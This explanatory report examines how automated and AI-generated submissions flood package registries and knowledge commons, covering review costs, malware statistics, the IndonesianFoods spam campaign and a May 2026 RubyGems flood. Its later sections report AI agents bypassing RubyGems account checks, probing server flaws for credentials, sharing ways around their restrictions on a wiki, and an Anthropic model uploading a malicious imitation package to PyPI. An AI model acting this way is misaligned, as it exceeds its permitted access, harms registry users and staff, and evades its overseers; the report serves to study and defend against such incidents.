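# Keeping open registries and knowledge commons usable under AI-generated flooding

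## What do open registries and commons depend on, and what does a flood of submissions break?

Package registries, model hubs, preprint servers, open encyclopaedias and open-source projects are public collections of work that almost anyone can contribute to. A package registry stores reusable pieces of code, called packages. Programmers seldom write a whole program from scratch, so their tools download packages from registries such as npm (for the language JavaScript), PyPI (for Python) or RubyGems (for Ruby). A model hub, such as Hugging Face, stores trained AI models and datasets. Preprint servers, of which arXiv is the best known, put research papers online before any journal has reviewed them. Wikipedia, the largest open encyclopaedia, lets its readers write and correct the articles. Wikipedia and arXiv are both knowledge commons, which are shared bodies of knowledge that many people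 add to and anyone may use.

Many packages come from open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Each project's maintainers decide what goes into it. An outsider can propose a change by sending a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and then merges or rejects.

Few people check submissions in any of these places. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files that year. At the end of 2024 it had one full-time security staff member, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), helped by volunteer administrators who often worked nights or weekends from a phone. arXiv receives roughly 24,000 submissions a month, Physics Today reports, and relies on hundreds of unpaid subject experts to look them over.

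AI systems can now write a plausible package, paper or bug report in minutes or less. A flood occurs when more submissions arrive than the people and systems that check them can handle. Much of a flood is junk, meaning submissions that are of little or no use to others, whether or not they are harmful or made by AI.

### From upload to another person's machine

Suppose someone has written a small Python library for reading weather data. The Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* describes the steps for publishing and installing it. The author adds a configuration file with the package's name, its version and the tool that builds it. The build tool turns the source code into files for distribution, normally a source archive and a "wheel", which a user's machine only has to unpack. The author uploads these to PyPI. A stranger then types "pip install" and the package's name, and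 pip, Python's standard installer, downloads one of the files and puts it where Python looks for code. If the library needs other packages, pip fetches those too, so the stranger may run code by people they have never heard of.

Nobody at PyPI has to approve any of this. PyPI's software rejects badly formed files and flags new project names that look like attempts to imitate existing ones, but neither check tests whether the library reads weather data correctly. The stranger who installs it takes a risk, because installing a package can run its author's code with the user's own privileges, as RubyGems warns in its security guide.

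If the weather library turns out to steal passwords, human review starts when a researcher or user notices and reports it. An administrator then either deletes the project or quarantines it, which blocks new installs during the review without deleting anything. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, which is quick for such a small team. But those times are measured from the report, and anyone who installed the package earlier may already have run it.

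The big programming-language registries have long published packages first and checked them afterwards. *categorizing package registries* (2025), a survey of how registries differ in design, lists npm, PyPI, RubyGems and Rust's crates.io among those where a new package goes live within seconds. The survey counts 18 registries that publish first and 18 that review first. Many of the review-first registries, such as Debian and Fedora, serve whole operating systems, and none is comparable in size to npm or PyPI. Their reviews mostly check the packaging and whether the package follows the rules. Very few of these registries systematically review the source code.

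The big registries had two reasons to skip review, delay and expense. hisham.hm's *There are two very different things called “package managers”* (2024) describes the lack of curation as a feature, because programmers can share a library at once without waiting for a middleman to judge it relevant or ready. npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability*, an old post, says that only manual inspection could guarantee that new software was harmless, and that this would be "prohibitively expensive". npm relied on users to flag bad packages.

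npm has since moved part of the checking forward. Under GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), a change of July 2026, software scans each new package before anyone can install it, which typically takes about five minutes. (GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, owns npm.) The package then goes out as normal, waits for a person to review it, or stays blocked. So "publish first" no longer quite describes the largest registry. The scan looks for malware, though, and a harmless package that is no use to anyone has little to fear from it.

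Unlike PyPI, code projects and preprint servers check submissions before accepting them. A pull request changes nothing until a maintainer merges it. Before a paper goes up on arXiv, moderators make what the page *Volunteer Moderators* describes as quick checks that it is in the right subject area and likely to interest professional researchers. If it looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper appears. SocArXiv, a social science preprint server, also moderates papers before they are public, and its *Moderation Policy* adds that acceptance does not indicate the quality of the research. Wikipedia is closer to PyPI, since most edits appear at once and other editors undo the bad ones.

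Someone or something has to sort contributions, whether before or after they are published. Following the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, Williams (2026) argues in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that every successful commons of this kind has an "integration" step that accepts or rejects work, such as merging a pull request or peer review. When this step comes before publication, a flood of submissions lengthens the queue and delays good work along with bad. If work is published first, bad submissions appear in search results, and may reach people's machines, before anyone has checked them.

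### The effort that kept numbers down

Openness on this scale worked partly because submitting something plausible took effort. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, a post from early 2026, describes how contributors in the days of mailing lists had to subscribe, read along for a while, learn the project's habits, format the change correctly and explain why it mattered. (The title refers to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. New students who did not know its customs used to arrive each September, until in 1993 newcomers began arriving all year.) According to GitHub, this effort did not guarantee quality, but it filtered for people who had engaged with the project.

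Submissions also used to give reviewers information about the contributor. Before language models, maintainers of LLVM, a large open-source compiler project, would often review every change that came in, simply because posting one was a sign of interest from a possible long-term contributor. One mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) could tell from the mistakes in a newcomer's patch what had confused them, but language models now hide those gaps in understanding.

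The old arrangement also had problems. According to the same GitHub post, high barriers kept people out, and projects worked hard to lower them, through pull requests and other means. Low-quality submissions also predate AI. The long-established projects Mozilla and GNOME built formal systems for sorting bug reports because most of the reports they received needed filtering, and automated scanners were producing waves of low-value reports well before language models were.

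AI has reduced the effort of producing a submission more than the effort of reviewing one. A submission used to take knowledge of the project and hours of work, and now it may take a sentence typed into a chatbot. Reviewers still have to check whether the code works, fits the design and is covered by tests, and whether the project can maintain it for years, as Afroz and colleagues set out. AI can help with some of that, and better models write better code, but maintainers may still not want a change that is correct. Maintainers quoted in *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how projects govern AI contributions, complain of thousand-line pull requests for features nobody asked for, which force them to decide during the review whether the change should be made at all.

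*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Baltes and colleagues of 1,154 posts about low-quality AI content on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News, in which the friction of reviewing was one of three main themes. Because the posts were chosen for discussing bad AI content, they can show what annoys developers but not how often it happens. Preprint servers have the same trouble. The Decoder reports that arXiv tightened its rules for computer science after a surge of review articles and position papers, many of them made with AI.

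### What one useful submission costs

As the share of useful submissions falls, maintainers spend more review time for each useful one they find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each review takes 15 minutes. Maintainers then spend 45 minutes per useful submission if one in three is useful, and 7.5 hours if one in thirty is. In general, if a review takes time t and a share p of submissions is useful, each useful submission takes t/p of review time. A project whose maintainers can spare 15 hours a week can review 60 submissions, so a drop from one in three to one in thirty would reduce the useful submissions it finds each week from 20 to two.

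All the damage comes from useful contributors being harder to find, since each review took no longer than before and no useful contributor got worse.

Under the "golden rule" in LLVM's policy, a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time maintainers take to review it. A maintainer cannot apply the rule to a submission without looking at it, and looking takes up most of the review time. For submissions as a whole, reading is worthwhile only if the average useful one is worth more than t/p, the review time per submission divided by the fraction that are useful. If one in thirty is useful, that means more than 7.5 hours of a maintainer's time, and few small fixes from strangers are worth that much. The maintainer would sensibly stop reading strangers' submissions, and the two good ones each week would go unread along with the other 58.

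The shares are plausible. curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, valid reports fell from roughly one in six to one in 20 or 30, and the project ended the bounty in January 2026. However long each review took, finding one valid report now took 3.3 to 5 times as much work. GitHub says that each report took hours to validate, which is well over fifteen minutes. At two hours each, the work needed to find one valid report would have risen from 12 hours to between 40 and 60.

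The model is crude because review time depends on how easy the junk is to spot. An experienced maintainer can reject obvious junk in seconds, but plausible junk has to go through most of a proper review before it fails, and language models make plausible junk easy to produce.

### Malice, gain and good intentions

Choosing a defence requires distinguishing between kinds of bad submissions, which the arithmetic does not do. According to Williams, Benkler held that a commons must protect itself from "defectors", who take its wealth for private gain, and "incompetents", whose participation does more harm than good. For registries and code projects, it helps to divide defectors further into those who mean harm and those who only want a reward.

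A malicious flood consists of submissions built to do damage, such as packages that steal from whoever installs them. GitHub wrote in April 2026 that people published more than 30,000 packages a day on npm and that hundreds of new ones a day contained malicious code. The review effort per useful package matters little here, because a single malicious package that gets through can hurt many people. The defences that matter catch such packages early or limit what they can do if they get through.

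Junk posted for gain is usually harmless to install. Its submitter wants a bounty, a token payment, or a record of activity to show employers, and cares little whether the work is useful. Participants in the discussions that Afroz and colleagues collected blamed a tight job market and people "farming" contributions for their CVs. As long as the reward remains and submitting takes almost no effort or money, it is rational to keep submitting, so the natural remedies are to remove the reward or make submitting harder or more expensive.

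Other poor submissions come from people who want to help. GitHub says that most contributors act in good faith. It sells the AI coding assistant Copilot, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is believable and fits some of the complaints. Maintainers of the Zig programming language describe a Copilot feature that expands a user's simple account of a bug into several paragraphs and adds false information. A fee or a ban would punish that user for reporting a real bug, whereas clear guidance and a small first task might turn them into a regular contributor. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small changes that they fully understand.

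A defence against one of these floods may do nothing about another. A malware scanner won't stop duplicate copies of a harmless library, and neither ending a bounty nor writing a friendly guide for beginners will deter someone who submits in order to steal. It is hard to choose the right defence because reviewers can't see the motive behind a submission, and motives can change. One person quoted by Afroz and colleagues suspected that some accounts were building up respectable histories in order to attack projects later.

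### What "usable" means

A registry or commons is usable if people can find good work in it and safely install or rely on that work, and if newcomers can still contribute.

An open registry depends first on people being able to find what they need, and even harmless junk can make that hard. *The Namespace Locusts*, an opinion piece by a Ruby developer, mixes jokes with unsourced figures, but it includes a search that anyone could repeat. The developer searched RubyGems for "mcp", the short name of a standard for connecting AI models to other software, and got 82 packages, half of which he or she judged to be the same thin wrapper under different names. Another programmer, who had a working implementation of a different protocol, had to settle for the name "simple_acp" because the obvious names were taken. None of this was an attack, but it made good packages harder for a stranger to pick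 out.

Safety matters because people install packages from registries. A registry that accepts everything is open in a sense, but it is useless if nobody dares install from it.

Openness to newcomers is the easiest thing for a project to give up, because the loss takes years to show. Research on open source describes how people start as users, then send small fixes, and eventually become core developers. Projects need these newcomers because maintainers burn out and leave. For this reason, LLVM's policy is to keep reviewing strangers' work despite the effort it takes. A project can stop a flood quickly by accepting changes only from known contributors, and its current users may notice no difference until its maintainers want to retire.

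## How large is the flood, and how much of it is made by AI?

The registries' own figures show fast growth in malware. Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, wrote in October 2026 that the amount of malware published on PyPI and then removed had risen 60% in a year, according to Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026). Cisco Talos reports that GitHub, which owns npm, issued 69% more malware advisories (public notices that a package is malicious) in 2025 than in 2024.

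Both figures depend on how much malware arrives and how hard people look for it. PyPI now quarantines some suspect packages automatically, so part of its 60% may come from catching more. But the foundation is a non-profit that doesn't sell scanners, and it counts what it removed from its own registry, so its figure is probably the most reliable measure of how fast malware is growing.

Ordinary publishing has grown too. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026), by the developer of a tool that looks for malicious code in new PyPI packages, reports that weekly releases have risen 30% since 2025. This figure measures new versions of packages rather than new projects, so a few busy publishers can raise it. One project released 389 versions on 3 March 2026 and another 392 the next day.

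### What security companies count

Security companies' figures are far larger. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* reports more than 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025, over 99% of them on npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* gives the exact number, 454,648. Sonatype sells a product that blocks malicious packages.

Most of the 454,648 packages were junk and probably harmless to anyone who installed them. Sonatype labelled 55.9% "repository abuse", such as packages that farm reward tokens or carry spam links, and 27.5% "potentially unwanted", which includes empty packages and demos with passwords left in the code. Only 3.9% (about 18,000 packages) stole passwords and keys. These shares overlap because, according to Sonatype's *Methodology*, one package can have several labels.

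The year's total also depended heavily on one quarter. *Open Source Malware Surges 140% in Q3* (2025), released in mid-October, put Sonatype's cumulative count of malicious packages at 877,522, and by the end of the year the count had reached 1.233 million. Sonatype therefore logged roughly 355,000 packages, more than three-quarters of the year's total, in the last few months, when researchers uncovered a huge token-farming campaign on npm.

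The next quarter was quiet, with Sonatype (2026) counting 21,764 malicious packages from January to March. Three-quarters of them were on npm, or about 180 a day, which is broadly in line with GitHub's April figure of hundreds. More than 30,000 packages a day were going up on npm, so at most about one in 170 was malicious by Sonatype's count.

Sonatype's running total of malicious packages passed 1.8 million by the end of June, according to its *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026). Sonatype had added about 450,000 of them in three months, as many as in all of 2025. It attributes the volume to repository abuse and to trojans, which are harmful programs disguised as useful ones.

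Sonatype's totals don't quite add up, either. It counted 1.233 million packages by the end of 2025 and 21,764 more in the next quarter, which makes 1.255 million, but it gave its total at that point as 1,346,867. It may have added older packages to its records. Subtracting one total from another gives only a rough idea of what attackers did in between.

Other companies get much smaller numbers from the same registries. OpenSourceMalware had 146,237 npm records and 10,940 PyPI records in its database of malicious packages in May 2026, according to its report *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026). Xygeni's *Malicious Code Digest 82* (2026) reports 206 confirmed malicious packages across several registries for the week to 7 August 2026. Others counted about 800 in a single npm campaign that week.

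These counts don't measure harm. Databricks, a data company, studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 to October 2026. Only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for more than 99% of the recorded downloads, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026). The other 5,000 or so, which are closer to what people mean by a flood, reached very few machines by comparison.

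### The IndonesianFoods campaign

In November 2025 several security companies reported that someone had filled npm with tens of thousands of near-identical packages. Many names combined Indonesian first names with dishes, as in "andi-rendang23-breki", so researchers called the campaign IndonesianFoods. The first packages appeared in late 2023, according to Snyk's *Automated Package-Publication Incident IndonesianFoods in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025), and bulk uploads followed, months apart.

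The packages were disguised as ordinary web apps. They contained a short script that made up a name, published a copy of the package under it, waited a few seconds and started again. In *Big Red*, the security company JFrog's analysis of the code, Polkovnychenko (2025) found that the script drew the names at random from lists of words.

The script published a package every 7 to 10 seconds, according to The Hacker News (2025). One copy running without a break would therefore publish between 8,600 and 12,300 packages a day, and within 11 to 15 days it would match the 130,000 new projects that PyPI received in 2025. (The Hacker News gives 17,000 packages a day, which would require one every five seconds.)

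The script does not seem to have been a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine), although several companies called it one. It ran only when somebody started it by hand, and OpenSourceMalware's *IndonesianFoods Worm Publishes 86,000+ Malicious NPM Packages*, despite its title, concludes that the publishers had created their accounts for the purpose rather than stolen them. Polkovnychenko thought the script was probably meant to use victims' npm accounts. Endor Labs, another security company, left open whether victims or the attackers had run it. The evidence better fits Snyk's explanation that somebody ran a spam script on particular days and uploaded the script along with the spam.

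The likely motive was to earn crypto tokens from the Tea protocol, which pays open-source developers according to a score for how much they contribute. Many of the packages contained a file that linked them to a Tea account. They also listed one another as dependencies (packages they need to run), which made them look more important than they were. OpenSourceMalware found at least one package whose description recorded token earnings.

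Sonatype, however, says that only some of the packages abused Tea and that most seemed designed to overwhelm detection. Polkovnychenko also considered that the flood might be a rehearsal for a later attack. But Tea had already attracted similar floods. Sonatype's *Crypto Enthusiasts Flood npm With More Than 281,000 Bogus Packages Overnight* (2024) describes a flood of 15,000 packages in April 2024 and another of 281,512 that July. Many of the packages contained code copied from a Tea-related project. The July publishers left the original wallet addresses in the copied code, so they may have earned nothing.

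IndonesianFoods did not need AI. A beginner could write a script that picks random names from a word list and publishes packages in a loop, and could have done so long before language models. Tea gave people a reason to run one. Snyk's account of the flood describes an ordinary script, but it opens with a comment from the company's chief innovation officer, Manoj Nair, who called the flood a reminder of what "AI-style automation" makes possible.

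The junk stayed on npm for almost two years because security scanners look mainly for code that does harm when someone installs a package, and this code did none. GitHub removed the packages after researchers reported them. Few people seem to have installed them, as the packages containing the script averaged 18 downloads a month, according to Snyk. But Endor Labs found some with thousands of downloads a week, and TechRadar's *Thousands of fake packages flood npm registry in major attack* repeats the company's warning that their owners could have added something malicious in a later update.

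### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the campaign run from about 4,000 packages to nearly 170,000.

| Who counted | Packages | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk | about 4,000 to 5,000 | copies of five original packages |
| Endor Labs, in TechRadar | more than 43,000 | at least 11 accounts |
| Polkovnychenko | about 80,000 | 18 accounts |
| OpenSourceMalware | at least 86,583 | 60 accounts |
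| Amazon | more than 150,000 | all packages its researchers linked to Tea farming |
| Sonatype | 169,538 | the campaign, in its review of 2025 |

The counts differ partly because they were taken at different times. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that Sonatype's count was just over 100,000 in mid-November 2025 and kept rising. Researchers who found more accounts also found more packages. Even the count of 86,583 may be low, because nine accounts on OpenSourceMalware's list have exactly 5,250 packages each, which looks more like a search tool's limit than a coincidence.

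Amazon used a broader definition. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* (2025) describes a search for Tea files, cloned code, machine-made names and packages that depended on one another in circles. The search flagged more than 150,000 packages between 24 October and 12 November 2025. It would also catch token farmers unconnected to the Indonesian food packages.

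Snyk's count is almost certainly too low. Snyk argues that the larger figures count versions as packages, but this is hard to accept because the script gave each upload a new name, which made it a new package, and single accounts had more than 5,000 of them. Snyk may still be right that the campaign was harmless.

Sources also disagree about when the packages arrived. Sonatype says the campaign created more than 150,000 in a couple of days, whereas Snyk and Endor Labs describe uploads spread over about two years. Endor Labs also traces the campaign to the April 2024 flood that Sonatype had reported. If that is right, Sonatype's total for 2025 includes many older packages that researchers only noticed that year.

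A single discovery of this size can look like a trend. Endor Labs says that more than 90% of the malware advisories in OSV, a public database of software flaws, date from 2025 (Supply & Demand Chain Executive, *Malware in Open Source Ecosystems Becomes Largest Threat to Supply Chains*, 2026). That year, Amazon reported the 150,000 packages it had found to the Open Source Security Foundation, whose list of malicious packages feeds into OSV. Attacks may well have grown in 2025, but one large filing of mostly harmless junk would produce much the same jump even if they hadn't.

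Most of the companies doing the counting sell protection against bad packages. When Sonatype announced its figures for early 2026, it also said its product had helped customers prevent 136,107 attacks, and JFrog, Snyk and Amazon all recommend their own products in their reports. Large counts help these companies advertise, which gives them little reason to leave out harmless junk. But there is no sign that anyone invented packages. OpenSourceMalware put its list online and Amazon filed its finds in a public database, so outsiders can check both. Snyk has the same incentive to report a large number, but it published the lowest count and told readers not to worry.

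### The npm campaign of August 2026

The August 2026 campaign was far smaller than IndonesianFoods but far more dangerous. Its packages installed a program that stole data from Windows, Mac and Linux computers and gave attackers remote control of them. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports more than 700 packages in 48 hours and lists 788.

Two counts of the same malicious npm campaign nearly agree. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) gives 846 "components". Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026), a security company's page, lists 865 "artifacts" but only 789 unique packages, presumably because some packages had more than one version. Most of the gap may exist because the two companies counted different things.

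The attackers seem to have automated the creation of accounts as well as packages. Each account published only a few packages, so closing one account did little, and npm's staff might have to find and review each account separately. The code also varied slightly from package to package, and either a language model or an ordinary script could easily produce such variations.

The claim that AI played a part is based on the packages' names. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that AI models tend to invent, so that people or agents who trust the model install it. Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware wrote cautiously in the report that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated" names, but the headline omitted this caution. Within a week, *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026), from Thailand's national cybersecurity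 response team, ThaiCERT, made a different claim about the packages' descriptions rather than their names, saying that the attackers had reportedly used "AI-generated package descriptions".

In Sonatype's simpler description, the attackers combined a few recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later"), with other words. This takes no more AI than combining Indonesian names with dishes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the campaign may have grown out of an earlier one called Moika, whose packages posed as companies' private ones. Names full of business terms would also suit that purpose.

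Somebody could test the slopsquatting theory by asking popular AI models for help with ordinary programming tasks and checking whether they recommend these names. OpenSourceMalware's report includes no such test, so the theory remains unproven.

### Evidence of AI authorship

Elsewhere people mostly judge by style. In *How much of F-Droid is LLM generated?* (2026), the app developer tintotint looked through about 100 apps in F-Droid, a store of free Android software, and sorted them into three tiers by how much of the code AI seemed to have written. The signs included machine-written introductions and AI systems that reviewed their own changes. tintotint, who admits to hating language models, also says there is no reliable way to tell and that anyone who cared about appearances could easily remove the signs. A survey like this misses developers who remove them, so it cannot give a trustworthy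 percentage.

The evidence from PyPI has a similar weakness. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* attributes the 30% rise in releases to AI because it happened as coding tools spread and because many new packages look machine-written to its author. AI probably contributed, but the article doesn't count AI-written packages, and automated release systems can also produce hundreds of versions in a day.

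The same author has found that malware detectors can mistake harmless new packages for malware. Many of the new packages run text as code, which is rarely necessary and is also a common way to hide malware, so they set off false alarms. Unless a person clears these alarms, a surge of clumsy but harmless AI-written packages will show up in the statistics as a surge of malware.

Admissions are much better evidence, but they are rare. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had uploaded malware to PyPI. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) describes the incident, and *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) recounts how an outsider identified the package. This settles the authorship of one package, but criminals have no reason to make such disclosures, and a hobbyist who publishes an AI-written library may see no need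 to.

AI agents flooded RubyGems in May 2026, but style, names, detector results and occasional admissions are not enough to estimate AI's share of flooding across registries. Two of the largest floods on record, the Tea campaigns of 2024 and 2025, show no sign of having needed AI, so a registry that screened only for AI-written packages would have let IndonesianFoods through.

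## What happened when AI agents flooded RubyGems in May 2026?

In May 2026 AI agents flooded RubyGems with packages, which Ruby programmers call gems. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching the web and running code. The public did not know who was behind the flood until four months later, when three researchers traced it to agents that OpenAI was running internally. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the registry.

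RubyGems is much smaller than npm. It had about 190,000 gems that spring, according to Alpha-Omega (2026), a Linux Foundation project that supports open-source security. Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the registry, was then hiring a small team of security engineers. The registry already had some automatic defences. RubyGems' *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (2025) reported that the registry's own systems detected 70–80% of the gems its staff ended up removing.

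### Six weeks of uploads

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the first package from an OpenAI agent to 5 May and the first with "oai" in its name to 8 May.

On Monday 11 May, monitoring software from Mend.io, a security company that helps protect RubyGems, flagged more than 120 new packages. Mend.io's Maciej Mensfeld, who is also on RubyGems' security team, removed them, according to the company's account, *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. But new accounts kept appearing faster than the registry could vet them, and they kept publishing packages. Kitts and colleagues count more than 2,000 packages over 11 and 12 May.

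RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts at 08:54 on 12 May, according to IsDown's *Outage in RubyGems* (2026), which reproduces the registry's status notices. At 03:17 the next day, the registry reported that the spam had stopped and that it had blocked the accounts responsible and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Sign-ups stayed closed until 05:12 on 16 May while staff set up a firewall and tightened the limits on creating accounts. People with existing accounts could install and publish packages throughout, and IsDown lists the incident as "minor".

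The agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June, so the new defences had not shut them out. The June batch took three hours, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). That is about 28 packages an hour, compared with an average of at least 42 an hour during the earlier two-day flood in May. Nobody has publicly explained why the June burst ended so soon.

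### 500, 2,000 or tens of thousands

The registry's early figure of 500 covers the malicious packages that staff had removed within a day of closing sign-ups, and it may leave out packages that were merely empty. Kitts and colleagues had four more months to look, and their figure of 2,000 covers everything they attribute to the agents on those two days.

Mend.io reports that thousands of accounts uploaded "tens of thousands" of packages, many of them empty, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts. ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026) mentions 29,100 gems published between 5 October and 4 November 2026, or about 940 a day. At that rate, 2,000 extra packages in two days would roughly double the normal traffic. Even 20,000 would equal three weeks of publishing and enlarge the whole registry by more than a tenth.

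Mensfeld himself wrote of "hundreds" of packages on 12 May. Mend.io also sells the monitoring software it praises in its account. But its engineer had an inside view of the registry, and the company may have counted uploads that RubyGems blocked or deleted before outsiders could see them. RubyGems could settle the matter by publishing the count from its logs. Until then, 2,000 is the safest figure, because it comes from packages that outsiders could examine.

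### What observers took it for

RubyGems first called the traffic a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send a server so many requests that it stops working for everyone else. The term fit the volume of traffic better than its effect, because the registry kept working. Within a day, RubyGems was calling it spam in its status notices, and Marty Haught of Ruby Central described "a coordinated spam-publishing campaign" by newly registered accounts.

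Others thought the attackers were after RubyGems itself. Mensfeld posted that the packages were "mostly targeting us, but some carrying exploits", The Hacker News (2026) reported. The newsletter Risky Bulletin described the registry's staff as the victims in its headline, *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*, perhaps because of that "us". Kovacs, in *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, took the target to be the registry rather than its users. Kovacs also quoted Mensfeld's fear that the flood was hiding something more sophisticated, though Mensfeld admitted having no proof.

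The closest guess came from Edwards (2026), who had read the packages' code. *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, a report for the security company Socket, found that the packages collected pages from the websites of three London councils, Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark, and stored the results on RubyGems as new packages. The pages were mostly public calendars and agendas of council meetings. Edwards named the campaign GemStuffer and was then tracking 155 packages and versions, most of which nobody had downloaded. One explanation Edwards considered was an automated scraper (a program that collects web pages in bulk) using the registry as storage. The others were ordinary spam, an experimental worm and a deliberate test of how far someone could abuse a registry.

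Both security companies also saw signs of a human planner. Edwards thought one detail of the code revealed a confident, experienced Ruby programmer, and that the attacker might be demonstrating what they could do to government systems. Mend.io inferred from the repeated visits to council websites that "Someone planned this." Neither company mentioned AI agents. Competent code and a consistent target used to be good evidence of a person with a plan, but we would also expect them from many copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

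### How researchers traced the flood to OpenAI

Kitts and colleagues published their report on 11 September 2026. They credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, who searches the web for traces of AI agents, with first noticing that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Their evidence comes from the packages, which were public.

They first ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and it rated them 100% AI-generated. As they acknowledge, this points to AI agents but not to OpenAI in particular. The rating doesn't prove that agents were involved either, because packages from a human spammer using a coding assistant could get the same rating.

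Hundreds of packages also have "oai" in their names, fifteen give "oai" as their author, and one lists a contact address beginning with "openai". Anyone could have added these labels as a prank, though it would be odd for a prankster to label hundreds of packages and then say nothing for four months.

The best evidence is a resemblance to an earlier case. The week before, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, with a fourth author, had published a report on abandoned wikis that described how AI agents took over DseWiki, a small German wiki, in May. The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026). A Reuters story, KSL's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging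 Face incident, researchers say*, calls this cheating on tests and adds that OpenAI kept the incident secret while it dealt with its agents' July hack of Hugging Face.

The June packages on RubyGems sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages sought different files, so the link between the main flood and the wiki agents depends on similar methods, particularly the mention in 1,397 packages of a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the researchers' report, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this resemblance the most convincing part of the case, since OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. The resemblance would also have been hard to fake, because in May and June nobody had yet written about how the wiki agents behaved.

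OpenAI then confirmed the incident, saying its agents "used the RubyGems platform to access the internet to carry out benign tasks" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*). The company added that it was still reviewing what its agents had done during training and evaluation. Its statement gives no number of packages, and RubyGems says it cannot tell who wrote them, according to Constantin. It is therefore still an inference, though a strong one, that OpenAI's agents uploaded all 2,000.

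The agents' tasks can fairly be called "benign" if they consisted of looking up council agendas, but not everything the agents did to complete them can. According to Kitts and colleagues, the agents also bypassed RubyGems' account checks and tried to exploit server flaws, including one that might have let them steal users' credentials. The researchers don't know whether the theft succeeded or why the agents chose this approach, because OpenAI holds the records of the agents' reasoning. Willison notes that one agent described its program as a "malicious crawler" in a code comment.

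### The package from an Anthropic model

An Anthropic model's upload of malware to PyPI was a far smaller incident, but it was more dangerous to anyone who installed the package. The model uploaded it on 18 July 2026 under the name mlflow-ui, imitating mlflow, a Python package that had about 778,000 downloads that day. Hakan found in PyPI's public log that the registry quarantined the package within 18 minutes. Anthropic counted 15 downloads, while Hakan found 19 in public download records.

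PyPI's defences suit a case like this one, where a single harmful package has to come down quickly. On RubyGems, the agents strained the registry's staff more than its users. Staff could have removed any one package just as fast, but a supply of new accounts would have kept them removing packages indefinitely.

### Deterrence without a profit motive

The agents that flooded RubyGems were using the registry to get information from other websites. Nobody stood to make money from the flood, so there was no reward to withdraw. The people who filled npm with Indonesian-named packages, by contrast, were probably after crypto tokens, so ending the payments would have removed their reason to publish.

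RubyGems also had little means of punishing the agents. When it closed an agent's account, the agent lost no income or reputation, and another account could take over while registration was open. A publishing fee might have stopped agents that had no way to pay, but by excluding them rather than by making the flood unprofitable, and it would have excluded some hobbyists too.

OpenAI has money, customers and a reputation to lose, so a fine or a bill for the clean-up could change how it supervises its agents, even though neither would deter the agents themselves. But someone first has to identify the agents as OpenAI's, which took four months in this case.

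### What closing sign-ups achieved

RubyGems contained the flood by closing registration, and did not need to know who was responsible. The flood came from newly created accounts, so this measure worked without disrupting existing users. Staff could close registration within hours and reopen it later, and they did not have to judge whether a particular package was junk.

The shutdown mainly hurt newcomers, because nobody could open an account for 92 hours, whether they wanted to share a useful library or spam. There seems to be no public count of how many people RubyGems turned away. A four-day closure is tolerable in an emergency, but if a flood like this came every month, registration would be closed about an eighth of the time, and some of the people turned away might not come back.

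### What OpenAI could have told RubyGems

Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the registry its agents were responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations and considers both bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to contact the registry.

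The first explanation is plausible, since OpenAI said in September that its review was still under way. That explanation would clear the company of hiding the incident, but would also mean that OpenAI let its agents publish on other people's systems without tracking what they did there.

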